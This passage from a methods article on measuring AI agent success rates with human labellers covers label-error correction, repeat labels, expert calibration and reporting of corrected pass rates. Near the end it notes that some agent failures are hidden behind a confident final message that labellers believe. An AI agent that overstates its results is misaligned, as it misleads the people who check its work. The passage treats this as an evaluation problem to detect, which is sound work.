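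Choi and colleagues extend their method to imperfect human labels, but they assume that people and the judge err independently given the true label, which rules out shared bias. A team can avoid that assumption by first using prediction-powered inference to estimate the pass rate the labellers would give, then correcting for the labellers' errors with a smaller sample of expert verdicts. This treats the expert verdicts as the standard, although experts can also be wrong.

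### A plan for one evaluation

Suppose a team compares two agents on the same 500 tasks, which gives 1,000 outputs. The team has three labellers and can pay experts to review 200 of the outputs closely. It assigns outputs to the labellers at random, and they don't know which agent produced each one.

- Each output gets one label.
- Each labeller sees 50 earlier outputs again, half from each agent, in a new order and after as long a delay as the schedule allows. That makes 150 hidden repeats.
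- A different 150 outputs go to a second labeller.
- Two experts review a random 100 outputs from each agent without seeing the labels or each other's verdicts, then settle their disagreements.

The repeats and second labels add 30% to the labelling. If the true success rates are 60% and 50% and the labellers make independent errors at the rates used above, their self-agreement will be about 76%. With 150 repeats, the 95% interval runs from about 69% to 82%. With 50 it would run from 63% to 86%, and with 400 from 72% to 80%. So 150 repeats are enough to judge the group, but 50 per labeller are enough to detect only large differences between individuals.

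The next table shows typical results, with approximate 95% margins. These margins don't account for both agents attempting the same tasks, which usually makes the estimated gap between their scores more precise.

| Method | Better agent | Weaker agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels without correction | 62% ± 4 | 55% ± 4 | 7 ± 6 |
| Expert verdicts alone | 60% ± 10 | 50% ± 10 | 10 ± 14 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both agents | 60% ± 9 | 50% ± 9 | 10 ± 9 |
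| Tuned prediction-powered inference, each agent separately | 60% ± 7 | 50% ± 8 | 10 ± 11 |

Here the labellers' verdicts serve as the automated judge's, and the experts' verdicts are the calibration set. Prediction-powered inference is the safer choice, because 200 expert reviews can detect a difference in *J* between the agents only if it is larger than about 0.2. However, it widens the margin of error on the gap between the agents, and the interval now includes zero. A team that needs a firmer answer would need more expert reviews, and the software in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) can calculate how many.

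The team should publish the raw pass rates next to the corrected ones, name the correction, and state whether the intervals include the uncertainty in the error rates. For each agent, it should report the labellers' false acceptance and false rejection rates, with the counts used to calculate them. It should also report the number of repeats and the delay alongside self-agreement and agreement between labellers. Fiedler adds that when these checks look bad, researchers should weaken their claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

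The team should check the second labels after the first 200 outputs, since changing the rubric (the written scoring instructions) later would mean relabelling everything. There will be few second labels by then, so only a large problem will show. If labellers later agree with themselves much more often than with each other, say 90% against 75%, they are probably applying different standards. The team should then rewrite the rubric and test it on new outputs.

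If both figures are close to 76%, as the error rates predict, the errors are mostly random and more labels per output will help. Taking the majority of three labels would cut false rejections from 10% to 2.8% and false acceptances from 20% to 10.4%. This would take about 2.2 labels per output if a third labeller judged only the outputs on which the first two disagreed. If the team has new tasks, though, it would learn more about how the agents compare by using the extra labels on those.

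Tasks that depend on opinion may need many more raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 for one set of toxicity ratings, and from 40 to 100 for the DICES dataset, when the analysis accounted for each rater's habits across items.

If labellers agreed with themselves 95% of the time but experts still found 14% or 15% of their labels wrong, the labellers would repeat most of those errors when they judged the same outputs again. If they also agree with each other, collecting more labels won't help. The team should read the outputs on which the experts overruled the labellers. If most are failures hidden by a confident final message, the rubric should require labellers to open the files and check the result before reading the agent's description of it.
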